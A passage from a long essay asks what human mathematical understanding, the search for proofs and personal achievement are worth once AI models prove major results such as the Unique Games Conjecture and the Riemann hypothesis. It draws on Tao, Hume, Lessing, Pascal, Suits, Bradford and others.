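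The conjecture matters because, if true, it limits how closely many problems can be approximated. One such problem is splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the maximum number of links. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard.

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist in Austin, had been trying to prove the conjecture for as long as her husband, Scott Aaronson, had known her. She tried to read OpenAI's paper the night it came out, and Aaronson published some of her messages the next day. The paper felt to her "like something written by someone who's on psychedelics". It invoked earlier work without explaining why that work applied despite known impossibility results. She called its central construction, a recursive code unlike those she knew, "alien craziness".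 She asked OpenAI's Astra model what one component was supposed to do, and it pieced the answer together from claims scattered across the paper. She thought nobody could read the paper without AI help.

By 10 November she had given a three-hour public talk on the proof. In complexity theory, a code is a redundant way of writing down a possible solution so that a few random checks will expose a bad one. *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026) says she explained exactly where attempts with two older codes had got stuck and how the AI's tree-based code avoids their limitations. She did not reach the soundness analysis, which shows that the test can't be fooled. Other experts were writing clearer versions of the proof.

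Moshkovitz went from bafflement to explaining much of the proof in five weeks, which suggests that bad writing caused a good part of the trouble. But she was about as well prepared as a reader could be, and this was one result out of 372. At five weeks each, all 372 would take about 36 years of one expert's time. The computing took about 46 days in total, at an average of three hours per result.

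Her effort also suggests that experts don't only want to understand things they can use. The release included proofs of the conjecture's main consequences, including the one about splitting networks, that don't rely on the conjecture. Experts could have used those results without studying the Unique Games proof.

### The Riemann proof

The Riemann proof is much harder to absorb. Its 17.4 million lines of Lean came with only a four-page note, in which Alpöge admitted that he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later said the figure of 250,000 pages for a written version was a joke. The real figure is about 60,000.

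Much of that was padding. By 25 November, according to Fukui, a rewritten version proved the same theorems in 112,827 lines, about 1/150 of the earlier length. A 265-page guide for human readers also appeared, but it reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. Three mathematicians have proposed an open collaboration to write a readable proof.

Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist who took up Lean to test a proof of his own, calls the gap between certifying a theorem and understanding it an "understanding debt". Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to close this gap, because they will be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas themselves.

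### Generating, verifying and digesting proofs

Terence Tao divides work on a proof into generating, verifying and digesting it. Panidapu, who heard him present this division at Stanford in May 2026, explains in *A New Consciousness of Mathematics* that digestion is the stage at which a proof becomes something one person can teach another. AI has greatly sped up the first two stages, but digestion still goes at the pace of human readers, so undigested proofs accumulate.

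In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) arrives at the distinction between having a result and understanding it by trying to write down what mathematicians want. "Solve as many problems as possible" fails because it rewards wrong proofs. Adding "and verify them" fails because nobody may understand the verified proof. He then adds clear communication, acceptance by other mathematicians, and finally a place in the standard theory of the field, where a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof". Moshkovitz was already looking ahead to that last stage on the first night, when she wrote that there might still be a proof using a more natural code.

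For centuries, mathematicians could reward people for solving problems and get understanding and explanations too, because someone who spent years on a proof usually understood it and had reasons to explain it. Tao argues that AI breaks the link between solving a problem and understanding it. He suggests that nobody should publish a result unless its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and that people should consider a proof incomplete if no human can explain it.

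Calling such a result "incomplete" seems right, but the rule about publishing is too strict. Thurston himself granted that people sometimes need a theorem only to rely on it. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would establish the theorems that assume it, even if nobody could yet explain the proof in a talk.

Some mathematicians doubt that proof was ever the main activity. At the July panel that Quanta Magazine recorded, Akshay Venkatesh of the Institute for Advanced Study said he thinks of his work as closer to storytelling. He explores a landscape and considers how to make it interesting to his colleagues. Ravi Vakil of Stanford agreed. He finds Fermat's Last Theorem far more interesting than Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, because Fermat's problem belongs to a long story. Attempts to solve it led nineteenth-century mathematicians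 to new kinds of number, and the proof joined two subjects that had seemed unrelated.

*Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* suggests that if a machine had printed an opaque proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990, people would have learned that the theorem was true but would still have had to discover everything that made the proof important. This is persuasive, although it relies on hindsight. In 1816 Carl Friedrich Gauss dismissed the theorem as an isolated claim that held little interest for him. A theorem that a machine produces today without any context to make it interesting may acquire that context later, if somebody looks for it.

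### Whether machines will explain better than people

Steven Strogatz, who co-hosted the panel, was not reassured. He expects AI to write better expositions than Martin Gardner, who introduced millions of readers to mathematics. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) describes an early version of this, in which readers could ask a language model to fill in the steps of a proof that a paper had left to them, in a form that both people and computers can check.

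Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, is more hopeful that people can keep up. In *Math after AI*, he points out that undergraduates now learn relativity and quantum mechanics, which took brilliant people generations to work out. This is possible because people keep inventing abstractions that condense a lot into a few ideas. Barak expects AI to compress its findings in the same way, though readers might not follow every step, just as nobody checks a computer's multiplication.

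Tao doubts that smoother writing is always better. When a person writes up a proof, traces of the struggle remain, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers can see from these where to slow down. He came to understand how Jean Bourgain thought by struggling through Bourgain's papers, with much annoyance. An AI that polishes everything equally can produce a text that is "easy to read and hard to learn from". This is a good criticism of current models but a weak argument about future ones, which could learn to mark the hard places and report their false starts. Tao told the Simons Foundation (2026), in *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, that current models are very opaque about how they got to a result.

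Lisa Messeri and M. J. Crockett warned in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) that scientists who rely on AI may believe they understand more than they do. They drew on experiments in which people rated their own understanding of a phenomenon more highly after hearing that experts understood it. They argued that scientists might produce more while understanding less.

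Newer experiments partly support this. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2025), Daniela Fernandes and colleagues had people answer 20 logic questions from a law school admission test with ChatGPT's help. They scored about three points above a comparison group but overestimated their own scores by about four. This tested self-assessment more than understanding. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun came closer to testing understanding in a 2025 study of how people learn about everyday topics. People who had read an AI summary gave sparser and less original advice than people who had followed web links, even when both groups had seen the same facts. Neither study involved researchers working in their own field, who may be better at noticing what they don't understand.

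At the July panel, Alex Kontorovich described something similar among students. He said test scores now form two peaks: students who ask AI about what confuses them do well, and students who have it do their homework fail. This is a teacher's impression, but it fits what Hills and Zagzebski say about understanding. Both groups can get the same explanations, but only one works to take them in. So even if Strogatz is right about exposition, people who explain mathematics for a living have more to fear than people who want to understand it.

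### If understanding matters only for use

A harder objection is that people may not need to understand the results at all. If understanding is valuable because it helps someone solve the next problem, the argument for human understanding weakens as machines improve, just as the argument for human theorem-proving did. Everything on Hills's list is an ability that a machine could acquire. Fukui writes that methods "only travel through minds", so nobody can carry the key idea of the Riemann proof to another problem until somebody grasps why it works. That looks doubtful, because in Huang's test a model refuted the sum-product conjecture without having read any account of the ideas the four human authors had started from.

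One answer is that understanding is useful. Even if machines use it better than people do, people may have special reasons to keep it, such as keeping control of AI. Another answer is that understanding is valuable for its own sake. A person who wants to know why the primes behave as they do does not get what they want when a machine uses the answer to prove something else. Accepting a prize in 2012, Thurston said that everyone understands a few things clearly and many things murkily, and that "there is no way to run out of ideas in need of clarification". *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) reprints the remark.

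On this view, other people's success doesn't make a person's own understanding redundant. If a mathematician hadn't proved her theorem, someone else might have proved it a week later, but that person's understanding couldn't have replaced hers.

The value of understanding justifies study as much as it justifies research. A person can understand a great deal by reading textbooks, and if machines come to write the best ones, reading may be the quickest way to learn. Anyone who wants to defend research in particular, or persuade the public to pay for it, needs a further argument. An advisory group of mathematicians has asked AI laboratories to fund the work of understanding what their models produce, which treats that work as a job in its own right.

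Ted Chiang imagined human scientists as interpreters in *Catching Crumbs from the Table*, a very short story that *Nature* published in 2000. It is written as an editorial in a scientific journal, 25 years after anyone last sent the journal original research. "Metahumans" with enhanced minds now make all the discoveries and share them by direct transfer between brains, which ordinary people cannot receive. Human scientists study translations of metahuman work and take apart metahuman inventions to see how they function. The narrator defends this work partly on practical grounds, since metahumans don't share human concerns and may have missed uses that interpreters can spot.

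If the metahumans supplied every useful application themselves, the interpreters could no longer defend their work on practical grounds. They would still be finding out things that no ordinary person knew, which is research by most standards. Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, writes that mathematicians are used to being "telescope and astronomer in one". An astronomer can make discoveries with a telescope someone else built, and a mathematician who works out why the Riemann hypothesis is true will also have made a discovery.

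If the metahumans also became teachers who answered every question at a level the questioner could follow, the interpreters could understand more, and sooner. But they would then be students rather than interpreters, because somebody could always have told them the answer. Mathematicians in 2026 are still interpreters, largely because the models' explanations of their proofs are so poor.

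## Whether searching is worth more than finding

Some people would be unhappy learning from a machine that could answer every question, because they like looking for answers. If the search is valuable for its own sake, research is valuable for more than its results, and the stronger form of the redundancy argument's first premise is false. Philosophers were debating whether the search has this kind of value long before machines could produce the results.

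### Lessing, Pascal and Aristotle

The German writer Gotthold Ephraim Lessing took the preference for searching to an extreme. In *Eine Duplik* (1778), a reply to a clergyman who had defended the resurrection stories, he argued that a person's worth comes from sincere effort to reach the truth rather than from possessing it, because possession makes people calm, lazy and proud. He imagined God holding all truth in his right hand and, in his left, only the drive to search for it, on condition that Lessing would be wrong for ever. Lessing said he would choose the left.

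People who repeat Lessing's story often drop the condition that the searcher will never find the truth. CRCNA's *Lessing's Passion and Human Goodness*, a post on a church website, says only that he prefers the search to the truth. The full version is much stranger, since people who search normally hope to find something.

Lessing explained that pure truth was for God alone. That made some sense in theology, where he did not expect to reach certainty. Nisbet (2021), in *The Rationalisation of the Holy Trinity from Lessing to Hegel*, describes Lessing's late religious views as experimental and sceptical, and translates a passage in which Lessing calls speculation about religious mysteries the best exercise for the human mind, whatever its results. His view makes less sense in mathematics, where accepting his bargain would mean a lifetime of writing flawed proofs. Anyone who follows Euclid's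 proof that there are infinitely many primes possesses that truth completely.

The mathematician Blaise Pascal had made a similar claim a century earlier, but as a description of how people behave. In *Pensées*, the notes he left when he died in 1662, he wrote that "the struggle alone pleases us, not the victory". He said that people like to watch opinions clash but get bored once the truth is settled, and that they will spend a whole day chasing a hare they would not have bought.

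Pascal thought people were so miserable when left alone with their thoughts that they would do almost anything to avoid it. They preferred hunting a hare to being given one because the chase took their minds off death. His examples of diversion include billiards, war and men who sweat in their rooms to solve a problem in algebra that nobody else has solved. According to his family, he once worked on a problem in geometry to distract himself from toothache. His view is therefore hard to use in defence of research. If a machine proved the algebraist's theorem first, Pascal might well have said that billiards would serve him equally well.

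Aristotle took the opposite side in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, arguing that people who know spend their time more pleasantly than people who are still inquiring. He thought the best human activity was contemplation, by which he meant using one's understanding of what is true, and that people want it for its own sake because it produces nothing beyond itself.

Aristotle and Lessing disagree less than it seems. For Aristotle, knowing is an activity, perhaps going through a proof and seeing how it fits together. Lessing was attacking people who hold a doctrine and have stopped thinking about it. A certificate that the Riemann hypothesis is true tells people the result, but doesn't yet give them much to contemplate. But if a machine explained the proof well, someone who agreed with Aristotle could be delighted to skip the search, while someone who agreed with Lessing would feel cheated.

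### Hume on the love of truth

David Hume tried to explain why people can enjoy the search for truth more than the truth itself and still care what they are searching for. In *Of curiosity, or the love of truth*, the last section of the second book of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he first argued that truth alone does not please anyone very much. A person can discover that two things are equal with a pair of compasses or by following a proof, and be equally sure either way, but only the proof is likely to be enjoyable. A long sum also leads to a certain truth, and doing it can be painful.

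Hume concluded that the pleasure comes mainly from using one's mind. People love to follow mathematicians' demonstrations, but they would get little pleasure from someone who merely told them the results, however much they trusted that person's judgement and honesty. He wrote that a person needs only ears to learn a truth this way. When volunteers certified the Riemann proof, most mathematicians learned the result in much this way. Someone who works through a proof that others found can still have Hume's pleasure, because he wrote of "the discovery or comprehension of any truth".

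People enjoy the effort of searching for a truth only if it also seems important. Anyone can invent endless algebra problems, but few mathematicians enjoy solving them. Hume found this puzzling, because he knew of scholars who had ruined their health and neglected their fortunes for truths they believed useful to the world, although nothing else in their lives suggested that they cared about the world. They would have lost interest if convinced that their discoveries had no consequences, even though they did not care about those consequences.

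To solve the puzzle, Hume imagined a man inspecting the fortifications of a foreign city. The visitor enjoys seeing how well the walls and ditches would protect the inhabitants, even if he hates them. In the same way, a scholar can enjoy the idea that a truth is useful without caring whether anyone uses it. A truth's importance adds little pleasure of its own, he thought, but it holds a person's attention, and mental effort gives no pleasure without attention.

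Searchers need some success. People who search for something because they enjoy searching come to care about finding it, and they are upset when they fail.

Hume thought hunting was the passion most like philosophy. A rich man who has no interest in money will walk for hours to bring home half a dozen woodcocks, yet won't bother to earn ten times their value another way. But he gets no satisfaction from shooting crows and magpies, because he considers them useless as food. Gambling is similar. Many gamblers would give up a sure gain in order to play, but are bored when they play for nothing. Their pleasure comes from the stakes and the play combined, which Hume compared to two clear liquids that become opaque and coloured when mixed.

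Pascal had also noticed that a gambler will be miserable if someone gives him his usual winnings every morning on condition that he does not play. He concluded that gamblers deceive themselves into thinking the winnings will make them happy. Hume's explanation needs no self-deception, because pursuing a prize naturally makes people care about it. That seems closer to ordinary experience. People get cross when they are stuck on a crossword, even if they would admit that the answer doesn't matter.

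Crosswords are also a problem for Hume, since solvers happily concentrate on answers of no importance. He may have been right that something must hold a person's attention, but it may not have to be the importance of the answer.

At the end of the section, Hume described a different passion, the curiosity of people who long to know what their neighbours are doing. They rely on others to tell them, so they have nothing to work out. He thought they wanted relief from doubt, which keeps the mind moving uncomfortably between one idea and another. A machine can provide this relief. If a machine settled the Riemann hypothesis, a number theorist who had wondered for thirty years whether it was true could stop wondering without having worked out the answer. The same person could also, without contradiction, be sorry that the search was over.

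### When the answer is already available

Hume's rich hunter could have bought woodcocks, so an easier way of getting the result does not necessarily spoil the pursuit. But the hunter brings home another bird to eat, whereas someone who proves a known theorem in the usual way adds no new theorem. If a machine proved the Riemann hypothesis, the result would be as important as before, but nothing outside a later searcher's own life would depend on whether that search succeeded. Hume's account does not settle whether this is enough to spoil the pleasure, which is a question about psychology.

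Physics students have been solving problems with known answers for a century. At the July panel that Quanta Magazine recorded, the physicist Janna Levin recalled having to solve Einstein's equations for a black hole, although she could have looked up the answer. She called it "a great moment in my life".

Levin didn't say which black hole she meant, but the simplest case gives an idea of the work. Einstein's theory has ten linked equations relating the curvature of space and time to the matter and energy in them. To describe the space around a black hole that does not spin, a student assumes that this space is empty, unchanging and the same in every direction. The ten equations then reduce to a few equations for two unknown functions of the distance from the centre. Solving them leaves one unknown constant. The student compares the solution with Newton's law of gravity far from the black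 hole and finds that the constant measures the black hole's mass. Karl Schwarzschild first found this solution in 1915, and anyone who repeats the calculation can see how a few lines of algebra lead to a description of a black hole.

Her story fits Hume's conditions, since she made an effort, the answer mattered and she found it. It also shows that a search can be worth a lot to someone even if nobody else needed it. But this is one person's memory, and she went on to become a physicist. Students who found the same calculation miserable are less likely to end up speaking about it publicly. She also knew there was an answer, which researchers usually do not. So her story is better evidence for the value of working things out than for the value of research in particular. Levin herself expected that a generation growing up with AI would need some convincing.

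Ravi Vakil offered the panel a closer comparison with discovery. He imagined walking through the woods on a newly discovered island and being the first human to see a lake that a drone might also have found. He said that both can be true and that the walker's joy is real. The comparison works well if the walker doesn't know about the drone. A walker who has seen the drone's photographs may still love the lake, but as a visitor rather than a discoverer. Mathematicians can usually avoid looking up a proof, but they would find it hard to avoid hearing that someone has proved the Riemann hypothesis.

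### Activities that never finish

Even before machines could produce results, people could lose a search when someone found the answer. After Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, he told the American television series *NOVA* that some people had complained that he had taken their problem away. He felt some melancholy about it too.

The philosopher Kieran Setiya gives a general account of this loss in *Midlife* (2017). He divides activities into telic ones, which aim at an end point, and atelic ones, which don't. Walking home is telic because it is finished when the walker gets home. Going for a walk is atelic because, although the walker eventually stops, there is no point at which the walk's aim has been achieved.

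Setiya thinks people who care only about telic activities have a structural problem. Until they reach a goal, they lack what they want, and as soon as they reach it, the activity that gave their life meaning is over. He recommends paying more attention to the atelic side of what they are already doing. A parent helping a child with homework, for instance, is also spending time with the child.

Research involves both searching and finding. A mathematician might do all of the following in a single afternoon, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November affected these activities differently.

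| What the mathematician was doing | When it is finished | After the machine's proof |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out whether the hypothesis is true | On learning the answer from anyone | Finished |
| Trying to prove it first | When anyone proves it | Finished |
| Trying to prove it unaided | On finding a proof | Still possible |
| Finding out why it is true | On understanding why | Still possible |
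| Thinking about prime numbers | Never | Still possible |

Setiya's distinction offers some comfort to a mathematician who mostly wanted to think about prime numbers, but less to one who mostly wanted to do research. People can walk without trying to get anywhere, but they can't easily do research without trying to find something out. Although a research career has no final goal, it consists largely of projects that do, and it will continue as research only while there are things nobody knows.

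Research questions are unlikely to run out. Pascal wrote that nobody doubts geometry has "an infinite infinity of problems to solve". But as Hume's point about algebra problems suggests, an endless supply of questions is no help if nobody cares about the answers. We could run short of questions that people care about and that stay open long enough for a person to work on them. That hasn't happened yet, since OpenAI's model left most of its autumn problems unsolved. If machines someday answer every interesting question within hours, mathematicians could still think about primes for as long as they liked, but it would feel much more like reading than research.

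### Whether it is self-defeating to prefer the search

It seems wrong to value a search more than its result, because the result is what the search is for. Aristotle opens the Nicomachean Ethics by distinguishing activities that are ends in themselves from those that aim at a product, and says that in the second kind the product is naturally better than the activity. A shipbuilder who preferred building ships to having them built would have a reason never to finish one. Likewise, a mathematician who preferred searching for a proof to finding it should hope not to find it, and perhaps avoid promising ideas.

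Hardly anyone behaves like this. One explanation is that people can adopt an aim because they value the activity of pursuing it. A hiker who cares about a day in the hills picks a summit and tries to reach it, just as a chess player who mainly enjoys playing still tries to win. Without the aim, there would be no such activity to enjoy. On Hume's account, the hiker will also come to want the summit along the way, and will be sorry to turn back 100 metres below it.

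This answers the objection to valuing the search highly, but it doesn't justify Lessing's choice. To search for a truth, people have to think they might find it. If God told Lessing that he would always be wrong, Lessing could imitate a search, but he could not sincerely try to find the truth unless he forgot what God had said. Lessing's admirers would do better to defend the weaker view that a search can be worthwhile even if it happens to fail.

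The objection also treats searching and finding as more separate than they are. Akshay Venkatesh told the July panel that he usually knows what is right long before he fills in the details of a proof, and that gaining this intuition is the most enjoyable part. Gaining this intuition is a kind of finding that happens during the search. A mathematician who spent ten years without seeing anything new would miss most of what people love about the search.

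Suppose a mathematician has spent three years on a problem, and a colleague offers her a sealed envelope containing a machine's proof. She might open it at once because she is desperate to know. Or she might ask the colleague to keep it for another month, which would be odd if she only wanted the proof but makes sense if she wants to find it herself. She values finding the answer more than being handed it, but she doesn't value searching more than finding. People who say they care about the journey often mean the same thing.

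People who value the search can go too far and stop caring about what is found. Steven Strogatz complained to the panel about people who defend school geometry only because it teaches patience and logic. He compared them to someone who plays football to exercise a leg, when other people play because it is "the beautiful game". He wants to do mathematics because its content is beautiful and makes him happier. On his view, the value of a search depends partly on what is being sought, which is much what Hume thought about partridges and crows.

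### The cancer cure and the coachman

The mathematician with the envelope is deciding only for herself. András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician, thinks the love of the search becomes indefensible when other people need the answer. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he disagrees with colleagues who say the goal of mathematics is for people to develop intuition and understanding through slow contemplation. Some of them want to reserve certain problems for people, and others want to ban AI from mathematics altogether. Juhász replies that the goal is surely to advance public knowledge and understanding, rather than to give researchers a rewarding journey. He admits that he fears for his own job too.

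Juhász asks readers to imagine cancer researchers who could find a cure within weeks by using AI. They decline, saying that the human process of running many experiments and the deep understanding they gain from it matter more. Nobody would accept this, he argues, and he applies the same reasoning to mathematics. If mathematicians' problems have no value for the wider public, people may reasonably ask why anyone should pursue them. If they do, keeping machines away from them works against the public good. He believes they do, and points out that researchers have applied several branches of mathematics to detecting and treating cancer. He adds that a readable proof from a machine brings new techniques that people can study and generalise.

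In Juhász's second comparison, a coachman sees the first cars and argues that the real goal of travel was always to experience the journey, with its beautiful scenery and cultural encounters, and not to get from A to B. Juhász says that wanting to keep AI out to preserve a familiar way of working is a form of Luddism.

The cancer argument refutes the view that the search always matters more than the result. A three-year delay to a cure could lead to thousands of deaths, and the satisfaction of researchers can't make up for that. But the search can be valuable without being worth that many lives. A surgeon who loves operating may still prescribe a pill that works better, without concluding that the love of operating was a mistake. Very few theorems save lives within three years. When a result has no foreseeable use, a delay mainly means that people learn it later, and the value of the search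 might outweigh that.

Juhász could answer that nobody can tell in advance which theorems those are. *Math after AI* quotes G. H. Hardy, who wrote in 1940 that nobody had found a warlike purpose for number theory or relativity and that it seemed unlikely anyone would for many years. Cryptography now depends on number theory, and satellite navigation depends on relativity. This uncertainty is a good reason not to hold results back, though cryptographers did not need Hardy's number theory for decades.

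The coachman is unconvincing partly because he speaks for passengers who may simply want to arrive, and partly because he has an obvious interest in persuading them otherwise. Taxpayers who fund mathematics for its uses are like those passengers, and a mathematician who tells them about the joys of the journey makes the coachman's mistake. Someone who walks in the hills for pleasure does not make this mistake. Cars did not make such walks foolish, and walkers can defend them without opposing cars.

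Most people who value the process of research still accept help from machines. Bhattacharya, in *AI is revolutionising mathematics*, argues that the value of art and science lies partly in the striving, and that anyone who judges them only by what they produce confuses the product with the process. He still welcomes tools that check proofs, suggest ideas or remove drudgery. In *Math after AI*, Boaz Barak calls curiosity-driven science good in itself, but rejects the mathematician Weinreich's call for "total opposition to artificial mathematics". He argues, much as Juhász does, that people who care about the applications of mathematics cannot refuse discoveries because a machine helped to make them. Juhász accepts that people can value a human proof as they value handcrafted goods, and that human and machine work can coexist.

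The remaining disagreement is about whether the search will survive if nobody protects it. Some mathematicians worry that a field will lose its direction when a machine solves its great problem. Juhász replies that we should doubt the importance of a goal if reaching it does damage, and that most solved problems lead to deeper questions. But a problem can be worth solving and also be the reason hundreds of people entered the field, and they lose something if a machine solves it first. Juhász's second point describes what usually happened when people solved the problems. It took them years, which gave others time to find the deeper questions.

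Bhattacharya worries, more practically, that once a machine has proved a theorem, few people may want to find a more illuminating proof, because prestige goes to whoever is first, grants go to new problems and students look for the next frontier. The search would then end without anyone having banned it. People are still looking for an explanation of the four-colour theorem, which gives some hope. But if the computer used in the 1976 proof had also produced a beautiful explanation, the only people still looking would be those who wanted to find one without its help.

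## Achievement when a machine could do the same work

People who want to find a proof without a machine's help usually want to achieve something. An achievement is a success that a person reaches through a difficult process and by their own competence. The work is no easier for a person when a model could have done it in an afternoon, but they may wonder whether their success still has much value.

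### Climbing Everest after the helicopter

The philosopher Gwen Bradford has developed the most detailed account of achievement. In *Featured Philosop-her*, a summary of her book on the subject, Bradford (2016) points out that many great achievements produce nothing of value. Nobody needs a person to be standing on top of Everest, for example. The achievement depends on how the climber got there, since a passenger who reaches the summit by helicopter has hardly achieved anything.

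An achievement has to be difficult for the person doing it. Tying a shoelace is an achievement for a man with one arm but not for most people. An achievement also takes competence, so struggling through a hopelessly confused process and getting the right result by accident doesn't count. Luck can still play a part, as it did in the development of penicillin, provided the person knew what they were doing.

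A mathematician who proves a new theorem alone easily meets both conditions. Someone who types one prompt and waits, as people did for most of OpenAI's October papers, meets neither. The process wasn't difficult, and anyone who can't follow the proof lacks what Bradford's book calls "the right sort of understanding about the final product" (quoted in Epoché Magazine's *How to Drive a Car*). Levent Alpöge's work on the Riemann proof is harder to classify. Guiding the models took skill, but he admitted that he had not mastered the mathematics around the argument. He seems to have achieved something, much as a trainer does when her horse wins a race, but getting a machine to prove the Riemann Hypothesis is a different achievement from proving it.

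Suppose a mathematician proves a theorem without help and without looking at the proof a model found last year. On Bradford's account this is still an achievement, because the model's proof did not make the mathematician's work any easier. Similarly, climbing Everest on foot did not become easier after a helicopter landed on the summit in 2005.

Washing clothes with a washboard is also hard work, so by the same reasoning it would be an achievement. Bradford accepts this, but says people usually have better things to do with the effort. She adds that people bake their own bread when they could easily get better bread, and takes such hobbies as evidence that we value difficulty for its own sake. In her view, the value comes from exercising capacities characteristic of human beings, especially reason and the will. A machine's success doesn't stop anyone from exercising them.

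This is a good reply to the claim that human research has lost all its value. But it implies that rediscovering a theorem is no more valuable than any equally demanding hobby, which would disappoint many mathematicians.

Effort may also be the wrong measure of difficulty, since a virtuoso can play a very hard piece with little effort. *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value* (2019) instead measures difficulty by how well others would have to do to compete. On this view, proving a theorem that a model can prove for a few hundred dollars may be extremely impressive if the competitors are all people, but isn't very impressive if they include machines. In sport we automatically leave machines out of the comparison, and we don't think less of a sprinter because motorbikes are faster.

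### The achievement gap

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm worry more about people who work alongside machines. They think an achievement is greater when its output is more valuable, when the person did more to produce that output, when the work required more time or effort, and when the person took it on freely. Automation tends to reduce the first three. They call the resulting loss an achievement gap.

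They distinguish people who direct machines, people who maintain them and people who follow their instructions. Mathematics now has versions of all three. Some people choose the problems and write the prompts, others check that formal statements match their intended meaning, and others could end up filling in steps that a model marks as missing. Even directing, which seems the best of these jobs, doesn't guarantee credit for the results. The designers of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, could not take credit for its most brilliant moves, because those moves surprised them too.

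*The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (Scripter, 2024) separates the weak claim that automation can open achievement gaps from the strong claim that it leaves people with less achievement on balance. In mathematics the weak claim is plainly true, since nobody who spent years on the Unique Games Conjecture can now be the one who settles it. The strong claim is less certain. Dana Moshkovitz spent five weeks making sense of the machine's proof. This work was difficult and highly competent, and it was possible only because the model had produced the proof. Still, it is hard to believe that explaining the proof was worth as much to her as finding one would have been.

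Danaher and Nyholm add that people can't earn more praise by making a task arbitrarily harder. Finding an easier way is sometimes the achievement. A mathematician who refuses to use a model could therefore seem to be making the work harder for no reason, although people don't generally think it arbitrary that golfers refuse to carry the ball to the hole.

### Proving theorems as a game

The philosopher Bernard Suits explained why in *The Grasshopper* (1978), where he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Hurka and Tasioulas, in *Games and the Good* (2006), set out the three parts of his full definition:

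1. The player has a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole.
2. The rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it, such as carrying the ball there by hand.
3. The player accepts the rules because they make the activity possible.

On Suits's definition, a mathematician is playing a game if she could use a model but works unaided because she wants to find the proof herself. She is not playing one if she works unaided because her university won't pay for a model. She is then like a farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine, and who would use one if he could.

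Ten years ago she would have been using the best means available, so her work would not have been a game. If she did the same work in the same way today, it would be a game, because someone else has since developed better means.

Thomas Hurka, who wrote the first half of *Games and the Good*, thinks success in a good game is valuable in itself, so calling research a game need not be an insult. Good games are difficult, and he argues that difficult activities are good partly because of their structure. He illustrates this by giving each achieved goal one point, plus another for every goal achieved as a means to it.

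Suppose a mathematician proves a theorem that depends on two lemmas, each of which depends on two calculations. If each result scores one point plus the points of the results it directly depends on, the calculations score 1 each, the lemmas 3 each and the theorem 7, for a total of 17. Seven unconnected results would score only 7. If a model does the four calculations and only the mathematician's own work counts, the lemmas drop to 1 each and the theorem to 3, for a total of 5. She loses more than two-thirds of her points by handing over the four easiest tasks.

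That seems far too harsh, since few people would think less of a proof because a calculator did the arithmetic. Hurka allows for this by suggesting that repetitive tasks may add little value. But the numbers show why a person who supplies only the last step of a machine's argument has achieved much less than someone who built all of it.

Hurka thinks that people who play a game for the love of it gain a second good, because they are doing something valuable and loving it for what makes it valuable. John Tasioulas, who wrote the other half of *Games and the Good*, instead thinks that play is the main good in games and achievement comes second.

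In *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes playing because you value winning from trying to win because you value the struggle, which he calls striving play. In Twister, for example, the fun is in falling over, but only if everyone is really trying not to. In *Defending Games*, his reply to Hurka and other critics, Nguyen argues that the value of games has a special connection to the struggle against obstacles, but that the struggle can offer beauty, education and fitness, among other things, as well as achievement.

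Nguyen's view fits games better than Hurka's does, since people also love games that aren't very hard. It fits research less well. Within minutes of finishing, Twister players stop caring who won, whereas a number theorist still wants to know how the primes behave after she stops work for the day, and might for forty years.

### William Seeker's problem

Suits also asked what people would do if they never had to do anything. In his utopia, machines supply every material need, and every truth is already on record. Two inhabitants get restless. John Striver wants to build houses by carpentry, although he could order one by telepathy. William Seeker wants to discover truths, so he has to avoid looking them up. By Suits's definition, both are playing games. Suits concluded that playing games would be the only thing left to do in utopia, and that it is therefore the ideal of existence.

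The Grasshopper, the character who argues for this, then has an alarming vision. The people of utopia decide that their lives are hardly worth living if they are only games. They convince themselves that handmade houses are better and that long-solved scientific problems still need solving. They denounce the computers as enemies of humanity and ban them. Eventually everyone believes that carpentry and science are necessary for survival, and the Grasshopper fears that these people would vanish if they learned the truth. Research Outreach's *Envisioning Utopia* (2020), an article on the philosopher Deborah Vossen's response to Suits, describes this ending as "a choice between delusion and oblivion".

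The vision resembles recent calls to keep AI out of mathematics. People who make those calls have other reasons too, including their students' education and jobs. But a ban meant to make human proofs necessary again would create only a necessity that everyone knows is artificial. Suits recognized this problem, and his utopians had to forget that they had passed their ban.

The Grasshopper may be too gloomy about games. Marathon runners know that a bus is faster, and they don't need to deceive themselves to enjoy running. But most of them also have jobs and families that need them, whereas in Suits's utopia nothing anyone does is needed. *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay* (Yorke, 2019) argues that we can't judge whether such a life would be ideal, because we can't imagine a culture in which nothing is done for its usefulness. This is a fair objection to Suits's larger claim, but a weaker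 one to the idea that research could become a game within an otherwise useful life, since students have always worked out results that were already known.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines technology so advanced that it makes effort unnecessary outside work as well. People could stay fit without exercise and have knowledge put directly into their brains. Seeker could then understand all of physics without studying it, so he could no longer say he needed to investigate in order to understand.

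Bostrom thinks a world where machines could do the same work as people could still be wonderful in many ways, with abundant pleasure and beauty, but that purpose would be harder to find. He suggests, among other things, that people could give one another purposes. If someone you love wants you to do something yourself, a machine can't do it for you. A group of mathematicians could want this of its members, and perhaps a research seminar already works a little like that. Whether the purpose would feel real probably depends on whether the others truly care or are only being kind.

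### Whether the goal has become trivial

Golf has a trivial goal, since it doesn't matter to anyone outside the game whether a ball is in a hole. People devote their lives to research because its goals matter. If research becomes a game, it may no longer be serious, even if it is still difficult.
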